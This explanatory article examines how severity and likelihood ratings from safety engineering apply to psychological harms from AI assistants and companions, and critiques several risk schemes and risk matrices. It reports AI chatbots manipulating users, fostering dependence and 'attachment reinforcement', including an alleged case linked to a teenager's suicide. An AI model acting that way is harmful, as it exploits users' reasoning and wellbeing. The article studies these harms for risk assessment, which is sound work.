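# Measuring psychological and social harms from AI systems with severity and likelihood ratings

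## What is hazard-style risk assessment, and which harms are psychological or social?

Safety engineers use hazard-style risk assessment to decide whether a product is safe enough to sell or use. An assessor lists the ways the product could hurt someone, rates the severity and likelihood of each harm, and compares the result with the level of risk the maker or a regulator will accept. If the risk is too high, the designers change the product and the assessor rates it again. The method spread through nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries between the 1950s and the 1980s, and it dealt with death, injury and damage.

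People now apply the same method to AI systems that hold conversations. These include AI assistants, general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT that people use mainly for tasks and advice, and AI companions, such as Replika, that people use mainly for an ongoing personal relationship. People worry that both may manipulate users, upset them, make them dependent, or erode their ability to judge for themselves. It helps to see severity and likelihood ratings applied to a case that suits them before asking whether they can handle these harms.

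### The method applied to a kettle

The standard vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), an international guide for people who write safety standards. A *harm* is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, and *exposure* means that the hazard can reach people, property or the environment. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how much exposure there is, how often hazardous events happen, and how well people can then avoid or limit the harm.

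Take an electric kettle with a loose lid, and some made-up numbers. The hazard is boiling water. Exposure occurs whenever someone pours, say 1,000 times a year. The hazardous event is the lid falling off in mid-pour, which happens once in 100,000 pours. In 19 out of 20 such events the water misses the person or barely touches them; in the twentieth it scalds them badly enough for a hospital stay. Multiplying these gives

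1,000 × 1/100,000 × 1/20 = 0.0005,

or one bad scald a year for every 2,000 kettles. The unit matters. Per pour, the same kettle has a risk of one in two million, which sounds a good deal safer.

The assessor then turns both estimates into categories. Suppose severity runs from 1 (no treatment needed) to 5 (death), with a hospital stay at 4. Likelihood runs from 1 (fewer than one in a million kettles a year) to 5 (more than one in 1,000), each step being ten times the one below, so one in 2,000 also falls at 4. A risk matrix, here a 5 by 5 grid, turns the pair into a risk level:

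| Likelihood | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 5 medium | 10 medium | 15 high | 20 high | 25 high |
| **4** | 4 low | 8 medium | 12 high | **16 high** | 20 high |
| **3** | 3 low | 6 medium | 9 medium | 12 high | 15 high |
| **2** | 2 low | 4 low | 6 medium | **8 medium** | 10 medium |
| **1** | 1 low | 2 low | 3 low | 4 low | 5 medium |

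The kettle scores 16. If the company blocks the sale of high-risk products and accepts a medium risk only when no reasonable improvement remains, the kettle goes back to the designers. They add a locking lid, which comes off once in ten million pours. This reduces bad scalds to one a year per 200,000 kettles, or likelihood 2. Severity stays at 4 because the water is as hot as before, so the new score is 8. The team must now decide whether anything else is worth doing and check whether the lock has created a new hazard by trapping steam. ISO/IEC also rank the remedies, with safer design first, then guards, and warnings last because users may not follow them.

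Companies draw their own grids, which are not part of the ISO/IEC guide. The guide defines tolerable risk as the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values, so severity and likelihood ratings alone do not determine the acceptance threshold.

Multiplying severity and likelihood ratings has its own faults, but the kettle is an easy case for reasons that have little to do with the grid. A scald happens at a definite moment, the injured person knows it happened, a hospital can count it, and an investigator can trace it to the kettle's lid.

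### From physical injury to health

The definition of harm used to be narrower. The ISO/IEC guide (1990) referred to reducing risks to "persons and property". The 1999 edition's definition began with "physical injury", wording that is preserved in Electropedia's *harm* (2013), an entry in an online technical vocabulary. The 2014 edition dropped the word "physical". The 2019 standard for risk management of medical devices made the same change, which Outsourced Pharma (2021), a trade publication, called subtle but very important. Under the current definition, a depressive episode is damage to health, so it can count as a harm.

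Practice has changed less than the wording. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) describes physical harm as still the core of safety assessment. Engineers study mental overload in pilots, for example, largely because an overloaded pilot reacts late. Guidance written for AI can be much broader. *Risks and harms*, from Australia's Department of Industry, lists infringements of civil liberties and rights under "harm to people", along with physical and psychological safety.

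Health is a workable category for depression or anxiety, but it less obviously fits a user who feels fine and has stopped making up their own mind.

### Behaviours, states and losses

Lists of AI harms often mix different kinds of things. The UK government's AI Safety Institute, in a passage that Fearnley and colleagues quote, traced "future societal harms" to a system's psychological impacts, its capacity for manipulation and its influence on democracy, among other things. Psychological impacts are effects on people, whereas a capacity for manipulation is a property of the system.

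Manipulation is something a system does to influence a person by bypassing or exploiting their reasoning. It is a hazard, like the kettle's loose lid, and it counts as manipulation even if it has no lasting effect on the person. Distress and dependence are states of a user. Dependence here means use that someone finds hard to control or do without, whether for comfort or for making decisions. Autonomy is the ability to form and act on one's own values and judgements. A person may not feel its erosion, and successful manipulation may depend on their not feeling it.

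Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *From Lived Experience to Insight*, built a taxonomy that keeps the system's behaviour apart from what happens to the user. They surveyed 283 adults, almost all of them through a paid feedback platform, and admitted only people who had lived experience of mental health problems and had also had a bad psychological experience with a chatbot. After discarding unusable answers they had 290 incidents from 279 people. About 70% involved ChatGPT, and the commonest purpose was getting advice. The team then sorted what people had written:

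| Part of the taxonomy | Classes | Broader groups | Example from the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI behaviour | 19 | Harmful content; manipulation and psychological control; violations of trust and safety; inappropriate delivery | A chatbot suggested that noises at home might relate to the user's past schizophrenia |
| Psychological impact | 21 | Dealings with AI; user behaviour; negative emotions; psychological safety; mental health; identity and self-perception | A user grew attached because the chatbot seemed the only place where they were heard |
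| User context | 15 | Individual background; psychological state; context of use | A user asking about diet had an eating disorder |

Because of its entry requirement, the survey cannot show how common these problems are. It does record the kinds of trouble people report, and it shows that the same class of chatbot behaviour can affect people very differently. Chandra and colleagues illustrate this with stories composed from several responses, including two in which the chatbot makes harmful suggestions. "John", restless after a row with his sister, gets advice to express his anger more directly; he dismisses it and trusts the chatbot less. "Leah", who struggles with stress and her body image, gets advice to restrict her diet and exercise hard, and ends the night in a worse state.

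A hazard assessor therefore cannot judge severity from the chatbot's behaviour alone, because it also depends on the user. ISO/IEC tell assessors to consider vulnerable consumers, including people at greater risk because of a mental condition. A kettle's designers can usually work out who those people are, but a chatbot's designers may have only the text of a conversation to go on.

Autonomy fits awkwardly into the taxonomy. It appears among the user contexts, as a trait that shapes how people respond to AI, and again among the impacts, as "loss of agency". Chandra and colleagues define that impact as an experience of diminished control, and the matching survey option began "I felt". In their example, the system left a user helpless by failing to interpret images and giving inconsistent answers. That complaint is real, but it concerns an unreliable tool. A user who had lost their own judgement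 without noticing would have had no reason to choose the option, or to enter a survey about bad experiences.

The severity question has a similar limitation, because it measured how far the impact interfered with daily life. People reported interference in 149 of the 290 incidents, and a barely noticeable effect or none in the other 141. Someone who hands every decision to an assistant might well find daily life easier, so the question could miss that harm.

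Chandra and colleagues warn that impacts which seem slight, such as over-reliance or attachment, may accumulate into something serious, such as friction with family and friends. This is diffuse harm, which builds up over many small events or many people and leaves no single incident to count. At Microsoft, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, responded by detecting risky chatbot behaviour instead of trying to detect harm from conversation logs. They built detectors for eight behaviours, including "attachment reinforcement", in which a chatbot asks the user to stay for the chatbot's own sake. In 6,237 chatbot replies from a set of conversations with delusion-linked behaviour, their best-performing detector flagged at least one of the eight in 14.9% of replies. After a reply was flagged for attachment reinforcement, the next reply was about seven times more likely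 than usual to get the same flag. Akpinar and colleagues stress that a flag is not evidence of harm to anyone, so actual harm still has to be measured separately.

### Where to draw the line

A safety assessment that goes beyond physical injury needs a limit on which harms it covers. Fearnley and colleagues at the University of York propose including psychological harm but excluding systemic harm, by which they mean broad damage to communities, social structures or ecosystems, such as discrimination by algorithms or the decay of democratic norms.

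They argue for including psychological harm by pointing to social media, where lawmakers came to treat such harm as a safety matter. The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023, for instance, defines harm as "physical or psychological". They also think psychological harm can feasibly be assessed, because psychologists already have tools for measuring distress, and they sketch a "bow-tie" diagram of causes and consequences to show how an assessment might begin.

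They set a low threshold for psychological harm, defining it as emotional or mental suffering or distress. This covers passing frustration, sadness or anger as well as the onset or worsening of a mental illness. They argue that requiring a diagnosis would disconnect the definition from what users experience. Any harm that meets the threshold enters the assessment, but a system is unsafe only if the *risk* of harm is unacceptable, and an assessor can judge a high chance of brief irritation to be acceptable.

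They give two reasons for excluding systemic harms. First, these harms are indirect and slow, they depend on politics, culture and economics, and nobody can identify them by testing a model's outputs. Second, if AI safety covered them, it would have to prevent almost every bad outcome and would no longer be a distinct discipline. They quote the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained after the 2023 AI Safety Summit that "safety" had come to cover "pretty much all values under the sun".

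The York group names manipulation as a source of psychological harm, which makes it a hazard. Under their definition, a harm occurs only if suffering follows. They cite the lawsuit in which Megan Garcia alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had manipulated her 14-year-old son into taking his own life, allegations that the company denied. Another of their examples is a system that keeps people watching a long video series by playing on their reluctance to waste the time they have already spent. If a viewer never feels bad about it, the system has manipulated them without causing harm under the York definition.

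Lost autonomy is out of scope, because the group's introduction lists the erosion of "mental autonomy" among systemic harms, beside misinformation and racial bias in healthcare. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, a later paper by two of the same researchers, sort these harms in much the same way. They distinguish a "vertical" widening of the word "safety", to milder harms of a familiar kind, from a "horizontal" widening to new kinds of harm. They place mental wellbeing under vertical widening, with an example that includes manipulative dialogue that leaves a user anxious or depressed. Autonomy appears only under horizontal widening, once under unjust social structures and once under existential risk. Fearnley and Habli take no position on whether the widening is progress.

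The York group's reasons for excluding systemic harm do not fit this case well, though, because one companion app steering one user over six months need hardly involve politics or economics. Like systemic harm, the loss is slow and hard to see in any single output, but so is dependence, which the York definition includes as soon as it causes distress. The group's list of harms also includes "cognitive atrophy", a decline in mental ability that could be painless. Their boundary seems to rest on two tests: whether the harm falls on a person rather than on society, and whether it causes distress. An individual's loss of autonomy passes the first test but can fail the second. Strained relationships raise a milder version of the problem. Chandra and colleagues count them as psychological impacts, while the York group assigns "social" harms to ethics, so a neglected friendship would enter a safety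 assessment only if it distressed someone.

It makes more sense to treat lost autonomy as a harm to individuals than to group it with damage to democracy, because an assessor can at least name a hazard and an exposed person. The drawback is that the assessor can no longer use distress as the sign that harm has occurred. Someone also has to decide how much independent judgement a person should keep while taking advice from a machine. ISO/IEC would have the assessor consult the current values of society, but these offer no agreed answer.

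## How do existing AI risk schemes rate psychological harm?

Governments, companies and researchers have written severity scales for AI, and several mention distress or manipulation. An assessor deciding whether a user's unhappiness is a minor or major harm has little to go on besides the wording of the levels. Most AI schemes describe levels of psychological harm with adjectives, whereas the kettle's levels referred to hospital stays and deaths.

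### The Australian government's five levels

Australian government agencies have until 15 December 2026 to start assessing the impact of many of their AI uses. The Digital Transformation Agency publishes the policy that requires this and supplies the assessment tool. Under its *Guidance for the AI impact assessment tool* (2025), an AI use is in scope if, among other things, members of the public might deal with the system directly without human review. A chatbot for citizens would normally qualify.

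An officer rates the consequence and likelihood of eight risks, without counting any new safeguards, and a matrix gives each risk a low, medium or high rating. The highest of the eight ratings becomes the overall rating, and an officer who is unsure about a rating must choose the higher one. If all eight are low, the officer can recommend approval and skip the full assessment. A single medium rating means doing the full assessment, changing the plan until the risk is low, or dropping the plan.

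In the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence guidance table*, psychological harm belongs under "harm to individuals, communities, groups, businesses or the environment", because it has no row of its own. The middle column below gives that row's wording about people, and the right-hand column condenses the row on the government's reputation.

| Level | Harm to people | Harm to the government's reputation |
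|---|---|---|
| Insignificant | "no real harm to the public" | Isolated issues, quickly explained |
| Minor | "isolated incidents mildly affecting the public" | The government sees poor management |
| Moderate | "noticeable negative effects on the public" | Government and opposition see failed management |
| Major | "significant public harm causing distress and potentially lasting damage" | High-profile negative stories |
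| Severe | "widespread, profound harm and severe distress affecting broad segments of the public" | The minister expresses a loss of confidence in the agency |

An officer can check whether a minister has lost confidence in an agency. The levels for harm to people are much harder to check, and they combine how deep the harm goes with how many people it reaches. There is no level for profound harm to one person. If a chatbot contributed to a single suicide, the harm would match the word "isolated" in the minor level and the word "profound" in the severe level. The agency calls its examples illustrative, so a sensible officer would presumably rate a death near the top, but would have to override the wording to do so.

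The rows are also inconsistent about distress. It first appears at the major level in the row on harm, but the moderate level in the row on privacy already includes some individuals who experience "inconvenience and distress".

No row in the 2025 table covers manipulation, dependence or lost autonomy. The 2024 pilot version, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence rating advice*, came a little closer, with a ninth row on AI that influences decisions, which the 2025 table lacks. But that row's levels described the damage from bad decisions, such as financial losses and harm to the environment. If someone had stopped making decisions for themselves but nothing bad had resulted so far, the harm would have been rated insignificant.

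The pilot version also put percentages on likelihood, from under 5% for "rare" to 91% and above for "almost certain". These are the chances that the risk will happen "within the foreseeable future". The pilot version does not specify whether it has to happen to one particular user or to anyone at all, and those two probabilities can differ enormously.

### Microsoft's four factors

Microsoft publishes a method called harms modelling for product design teams. *Responsible innovation* describes it as an "informal framework", and *Foundations of assessing harm* calls it qualitative. The team writes sentences from a template: if someone used this feature for this purpose, then this group could experience this harm. Separate templates cover unintended use, system errors and deliberate misuse.

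The team then considers four factors for each type of harm: severity, scale, probability and frequency. An example chart from Microsoft lists ten types and rates the overall potential of each as low, moderate or high. It lists emotional or psychological distress under risk of injury, and manipulation under the erosion of social and democratic structures. Both are rated high in the example, while physical damage is rated low.

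Separating scale from severity fixes the problem with the Australian scheme, because a team can record a grave harm that reaches very few people. Rating frequency is also useful, since a chatbot that asks a user to stay a little longer does little harm if it asks once but might do more if it asks every night. However, the chart does not define high severity or high frequency, or give a rule for combining the four factors into one rating.

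Microsoft's *Risk Assessment Program* defines severity more precisely for harm in the company's own workplaces. The lowest level is an injury or illness that needs no medical treatment, the next needs first aid, and the one above that needs treatment beyond first aid. With these definitions, two people would probably give a cut hand the same rating. Product managers have no comparable criteria for rating a user's attachment to a chatbot.

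The GitHub user johnmaeda (2023) posted a condensed copy of Microsoft's list of harms. It includes "addiction/attention hijacking", with video game loot boxes as the example, and misplaced trust in a chatbot for mental health counselling. The copy is part of a prompt that asks a language model to fill in the whole grid for any product, rating each factor from very low to very high. The model will always produce ratings, but it has no more definitions to work from than a product manager does. Microsoft's public pages may also be behind its current practice, since its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) announced a re-engineered version of its Responsible AI Standard.

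Loose wording matters more when the raters want the product to ship. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, argue that teams tend to describe risks as manageable because a higher rating may delay a launch or cost money. They would replace the direct questions with 64 observable factors. For example, an assessor would judge the likelihood of a biased outcome by checking whether anyone has tested for bias and how often it has come up before. This seems an improvement for risks that organisations already test for, but a team worried about dependence would first have to know what to test.

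A scheme can also rate facts that are easy to check instead of the harm itself. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, published a framework that names nearly all the harms at issue here. Its list of emotional and psychological injuries includes addiction and "loss of autonomy", described as involuntary thoughts or feelings, or actions that are out of character or against the person's will. But one scoring instruction covers the entire list, along with identity theft and harassment. An assessor gives a 5 if the developers have not systematically prevented unwanted uses of the system, and a 1 if they have.

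Under that instruction, the score measures developers' effort to prevent unwanted uses, so an app could get a 1 if its developers had tried hard, even if it still left many users dependent. The instruction fits AI companions especially badly because long daily conversations are the product's purpose and hardly count as an unwanted use. SCSP's *Calculating Magnitude of Each Specific Harm/Benefit* has assessors multiply a severity score by a likelihood score. Using the effort score for severity would probably count the safeguards twice, because safeguards also lower the likelihood.

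### Rating incidents after they happen

The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates harm from incidents that have already been reported. According to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*, it classifies 1,600 incidents from the public AI Incident Database. A language model reads the reports on each incident and assigns a level from negligible to catastrophic in each of 13 categories of harm.

The ten original harm categories listed in the AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* ranged from physical harm to privacy infringement but did not include psychological harm. The nearest category was "toxic or malicious content". The ten came from a taxonomy by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, whose *Adding Structure to AI Harm* left severity to future versions of its framework. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, CSET classes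 psychological harm as "intangible", together with invasions of privacy and violations of rights, and people identify such harms less consistently than injuries or financial losses. The MIT team has since added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge and beliefs) and child sexual exploitation.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* has several limits, which its team acknowledges. It rates individual incidents, so it misses diffuse harms such as the displacement of workers, which is the team's example, or dependence that grows over hundreds of conversations. Reporting is voluntary, so the sample is biased. A death that leads to a lawsuit is likely to reach the database, but a contented user who talks to a chatbot for five hours a day is not. "Negligible" also includes incidents with no reported harm of the type in question, so for psychological harm it may only mean that no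 report mentioned how anyone felt. The team does not claim that a given severity level is equally bad in every category, and it is hard to determine whether these harms can share one scale.

TIME reported that the language-model rating method had "yet to be fully validated". The MIT team now says the model agrees with the experts' consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, and an article with the details is forthcoming. This is less reassuring if experts often disagree about psychological harm in particular.

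The OECD runs a monitor that classifies AI events in the news as incidents if AI has caused harm and as hazards if it plausibly could. Its entry *Microsoft's AI Assistant 'Scout' Designed to Foster User Addiction, Raising Harm Concerns* (2026) covers a memo that discussed making users addicted to an AI assistant. The monitor's AI-generated explanation classifies the case as a hazard of psychological harm because the news article contained no evidence that any user had yet been harmed. This separates the source of harm from the harm itself, as the ISO/IEC vocabulary requires. It also means that a product could make many people dependent and still be classified as a hazard until someone published evidence that it had.

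For MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*, experts considered 24 AI risks over the years 2025 to 2030. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was. For example, an expert could put 70 points on minor harm and 5 on severe harm. Psychological harm often needs to be rated across several levels rather than assigned a single one, because its severity depends so much on the user.

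### The threshold in EU law

The EU's AI Act does not grade manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) bans certain systems outright, and DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, breaks the ban into four conditions:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The objective or the effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour.
- The system appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision, and they make one that they would not otherwise have made.
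- This is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to that person or to someone else.

The EU AI Act's ban on AI systems that distort behaviour applies even if nobody intended to deceive. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* traces this to amendments made while the law was in draft, which extended the ban to cover distortion that is an effect of a system rather than its aim, as well as harm to groups. Breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its annual global turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

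The main difficulty is deciding what counts as "significant harm". Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, another law firm's summary, reports that the term includes psychological harm as well as physical, financial and economic harm. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* call the concept "nuanced and context dependent" and list considerations that include the severity of the harm, its context and cumulative effects. Including cumulative effects is helpful because it lets a regulator add up many small events. But the Commission recommends judging case by case, so a company cannot look up how much loneliness or anxiety is significant.

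The ban does not cover dependence that arises without a manipulative technique, or manipulation that does no significant harm. It may not cover lost autonomy by itself either, because impairing someone's ability to decide is only one of the four conditions, and significant harm is another.

Recent changes to the EU AI Act do not settle these questions. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports that an amending regulation added two prohibitions to Article 5 that apply from 2 December 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the same regulation moved the deadlines for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028.

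In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice for the most capable general-purpose models. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On manipulation, the code is mainly concerned with models that could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions, so it is a poor fit for a companion app that slowly isolates one user.

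### Standards and product ratings

The British standard BS 8611, first published in 2016, comes closest to applying the severity and likelihood ratings used for physical hazards to psychological and social harms. This guide to the ethical design of robots defines "ethical harm" as anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being. Designers following it assess ethical hazards, including deception and addiction, much as they would assess the risk of a robot's arm hitting someone. ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, guides organisations through assessing and documenting how an AI system may affect individuals and societies.

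Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews media for families, rates whole products. In April 2025, after testing Character.AI, Replika and Nomi, it judged that social AI companions posed an "unacceptable" risk to people under 18. A parent can act on that rating immediately, but it does not distinguish a product that upsets many teenagers slightly from one that harms a few of them badly.

Researchers have developed finer ratings for autonomy. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) rates real conversations with AI assistants for their potential to disempower the user, such as when an assistant writes the complete script for a personal decision and the user appears to follow it word for word. Like the detectors from Akpinar and colleagues, these ratings cover the conversation and don't measure what happens to the user afterward.

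### One user under three schemes

In an invented case, a man in his twenties starts talking to a companion chatbot in January. On most nights, when he says goodbye, it asks him to stay. By the end of June he has stopped answering his friends' messages. He sleeps and works normally, and he tells anyone who asks that he is happier than before. Because the Australian tool applies only to government, the example assumes that an agency offers this chatbot to 10,000 lonely people and expects 1 in 50 of them, or 200, to withdraw from their friends in the same way.

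An officer using the Australian tool might call the consequence minor, since the effects are mild and the user is not distressed, or moderate, since 200 people losing their social circles is a noticeable effect on the public. The likelihood for any one user is 2%, which is "rare" on the pilot version's scale. The matrix in *Risk assessment for use of AI*, an earlier Digital Transformation Agency policy page, rates a rare risk as low with either consequence, and the officer's agency could skip the full assessment. But the chance that at least one of the 10,000 users withdraws is practically 100%, or "almost certain", and the same matrix then gives medium for a minor consequence and high for a moderate one. An officer who is unsure must choose the higher rating, so the risk should be rated high. That assumes the officer thinks of this harm, which none of the tool's eight rows is likely to prompt.

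A team using Microsoft's harms modelling would probably rate distress low, because the man feels fine. It could well rate manipulation high, because the chatbot pressed him each night to stay. Both ratings would appear on the same chart, which gives a fairer picture than the single Australian rating. But another team could call the nightly request a friendly habit and rate manipulation low, and nothing in the chart would show that this was wrong.

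The MIT tracker would most likely contain no rating for this case, because the man has no complaint and his friends may only think that he has drifted away. If one of them did submit a report, the language model would rate a single incident, with no information about the other 199.

| Scheme | Likely rating | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Australian tool | Low, medium or high | Whether likelihood refers to one user or to all 10,000 |
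| Microsoft's harms modelling | Distress low, manipulation high | Whether the team sees the nightly request as pressure |
| MIT tracker | None | Whether anyone reports the case |

Suppose that in July the man and the other 199 become depressed, and some see a doctor. The consequence on the Australian scale rises to major, for distress and potentially lasting damage. The matrix then rates the risk as at least medium, even if it is rare, so the agency must complete the full assessment. The rating in Microsoft's distress row also rises. The MIT tracker still depends on someone reporting the harm, but a patient with a diagnosis is more likely to do so than a man who thinks he is happy.

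## Does combining severity and likelihood give a sound ranking?

The kettle's new lid made bad scalds 100 times rarer, but the kettle's score only fell from 16 to 8. Anyone who read the scores as amounts of risk would think the lid had removed half the danger, when it had removed 99% of it. This happens because the assessor multiplied numbers that were only labels. Multiplying labels can also rank hazards in the wrong order, which matters more because people use a risk matrix mainly to decide what to deal with first.

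### Multiplying labels

A severity score of 4 means "worse than 3, not as bad as 5". The scale is ordinal, so it ranks harms without measuring how far apart they are. Finishing positions in a race are also ordinal, and fourth place doesn't mean the runner took twice as long as the runner in second. Weights are different, because four kilos is twice as heavy as two. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that nobody would multiply the words "high risk" by "low severity", yet the same operation seems sensible once the words have numbers attached.

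Any rising series of numbers preserves the order of the rating levels, so whoever designs the matrix can choose one. Krisper lists several, including 1 to 5 and 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. In an invented example, chatbot medical advice that kills a user has severity 5 and likelihood 1, while a rude chatbot reply that spoils a user's evening has severity 2 and likelihood 3.

| Scoring method | Fatal advice | Rude reply | Ranked as worse |
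|---|---|---|---|
| Labels 1 to 5, multiplied | 5 × 1 = 5 | 2 × 3 = 6 | Rude reply |
| Labels 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, multiplied | 16 × 1 = 16 | 2 × 4 = 8 | Fatal advice |
| Labels 5 to 1, multiplied, lowest product is worst | 1 × 5 = 5 | 4 × 3 = 12 | Fatal advice |
| Labels 1 to 5, added | 5 + 1 = 6 | 2 + 3 = 5 | Fatal advice |

The facts about the two hazards are the same in every row. Three of the four methods rank the fatal advice first, but that is no reason to trust them, because none of the labels shows how much worse a death is than a bad evening.

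IEC 31010, the international standard on risk assessment techniques, advises against doing arithmetic on ordinal scales. Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2021) reproduces the standard's 2019 edition unchanged.

Arithmetic on the scores does work if each step up a scale stands for a known multiple. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* includes an example from shipping in which the assessor adds the two scores, and the total behaves like a logarithm of the risk. If every step on both axes means "ten times more", one extra point always means ten times the risk. Each of the kettle's likelihood steps already means ten times more. For its severity steps to match, someone would have to establish that a hospital stay is ten times as bad as the level below it. It is far from clear that anyone could establish such multiples for distress or dependence.

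### What Cox found

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) examined mathematically how well a risk matrix reproduces the true ranking of hazards by risk. He assumed that every hazard has a true numerical severity and likelihood, and that its risk is the product of the two.

A risk matrix that combines severity and likelihood cannot rank hazards perfectly, and Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* gives a geometric reason. On a graph of likelihood against severity, hazards of equal risk lie on a downward curve, because a worse harm has to be rarer to carry the same risk. The matrix's cells have straight edges, so these curves cut through them, and two hazards with the same risk can get different ratings.

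To see what a matrix could still achieve, Cox set three modest conditions. Every hazard with a high rating should be riskier than every hazard with a low one. A small change in a hazard should not move it straight from low to high. Equal risks should get equal ratings, at least at the top and bottom of the scale. In a 5 by 5 grid with evenly spaced categories, these conditions mean that every cell in the lowest severity column must be rated low, however often the harm happens. One grid that satisfies them has 3 high cells, 5 medium and 17 low.

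Such a grid has poor resolution because it ranks two hazards dependably only when one is high and the other is low. Cox estimated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare less than 10% of random pairs. Pickering and Cowley (2010), in *Risk matrices*, give the calculation for the grid above: 3/25 × 17/25 = 0.082, or about 8%. That is the chance that the first hazard is high and the second is low. Counting the opposite order doubles it to 16%, which still leaves about five pairs in six without a dependable ranking. The calculation assumes that hazards are spread evenly over the grid, but real hazards rarely are.

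Cox also described range compression, in which very different risks get the same rating. If each severity and likelihood category covers a tenfold range, risks in the same cell can differ by a factor of 100, as the Ministry of Defence acknowledges in its guidance.

Cox's most serious finding concerns hazards whose severity and likelihood are negatively correlated, meaning that the worse harms tend to be the rarer ones. For these, a matrix can be worse than choosing at random. A 2 by 2 grid is enough to see why. Let both axes run from 0 to 1 and cut each of them at 0.5. A hazard is high if both values are above the cut, low if both are below it, and medium otherwise. Now suppose that for every hazard

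likelihood = 0.75 − severity.

Four hazards on that line come out as follows:

| Severity | Likelihood | Risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |

Both low hazards are riskier than both medium ones, and the pattern holds along the whole line. Hazards with a severity between 0.25 and 0.5 are rated low and have a risk between 0.125 and 0.141. Those outside that range are rated medium and have a risk below 0.125. A manager who deals with the medium hazards first will therefore be wrong every time, while tossing a coin would be right half the time.

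In practice, more severe hazards are often less likely, though not in exact proportion. Safety work concentrates on the worst harms and makes them rare, so the frequent ones are mostly mild. The same may well be true of chatbots, if many users are slightly upset and very few are seriously harmed.

### A test on blood transfusions

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for a real case with this pattern. They used Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996, mostly for blood donors, on how common twelve infections transmitted by donated blood were. They adapted severity categories from the UK's National Health Service, ranging from minimal injury to death, and gave them values from 10 to 100,000, each ten times the one before. HIV had a severity of 100,000 and a frequency of one in a million, while the much milder TT virus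 had a severity of 10 and a frequency of three in ten.

The correlation between severity and frequency was −0.81, where −1 would mean that the two orders were exactly opposite. The matrix still ranked the infections fairly well, although Cox's argument implies that it should have ranked them poorly. The infections rated as medium had higher calculated risks than those rated as low. However, range compression was severe, as the low category contained risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range.

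None of the twelve infections fell in the middle of the frequency range, so the researchers fitted a curve to the data and used it to generate four extra points. Lower risks were rated above higher ones only after these points were added. Two of these points, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, were rated medium, while the TT virus, with a risk of 3, was rated low.

This is weak evidence that reversals are common in practice, but it is not very reassuring either. The researchers used their own judgements of severity in both the matrix and the calculated risks, which guaranteed some agreement between the two. Vatanpour and colleagues offer no replacement for matrices and do not want to abandon them. They conclude that a matrix should "inform, but not drive" decisions, and that users should first consider whether the worst hazards on their list are also the rarest.

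A team assessing an AI companion would struggle to run even this test, which needs a frequency for every harm on the list.

### Adding up small harms

Krisper retells an example of Cox's about two fuel leaks. One tank spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both leaks would arguably count as frequent, but the one-ounce spill would be negligible and the ten-pound spill would be marginal or worse. The matrix therefore rates the first leak medium and the second high, even though the first tank loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

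Diffuse harm resembles the first leak. Suppose that every night a companion chatbot asks a user to keep chatting, and the user loses five minutes of sleep each time. The lost minutes add up to about 30 hours a year. But 365 severity scores of 1 can't be added in the same way, because the total would have no meaning on a scale that stops at 5.

IEC 31010, in the Standards Malaysia edition, warns that a risk matrix gives no way to decide how many low risks amount to a medium one, or whether one low risk that occurs many times should count as medium. The previous edition, from 2009, contained the same warning. The standard also notes that a single pair of values may not describe a risk adequately when the consequences build up through continuing exposure. For chemicals, it says the usual approach is a curve that relates the dose to the probability of harm. Simply adding up the hours wouldn't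 work for lost sleep either, since losing five minutes a night for a year is quite different from losing the same total, about 30 hours, in one week.

An assessor can partly avoid the problem by rating a year of use instead of one conversation. The assessor then rates the isolation or exhaustion at the end of the year, which is much easier to place on a severity scale than one request to stay. This works only if the assessor already has some idea of what a year of use does to people. It also doesn't address the other kinds of accumulation. A chatbot may flatter its users, send them notifications at night and discourage them from leaving, and each feature may get a low rating even though together they keep people up until three in the morning.

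The Australian government's tool takes the highest risk rating as the overall rating. This avoids adding ratings together, but it gives an AI use with eight medium risks the same overall rating as a use with one medium risk.

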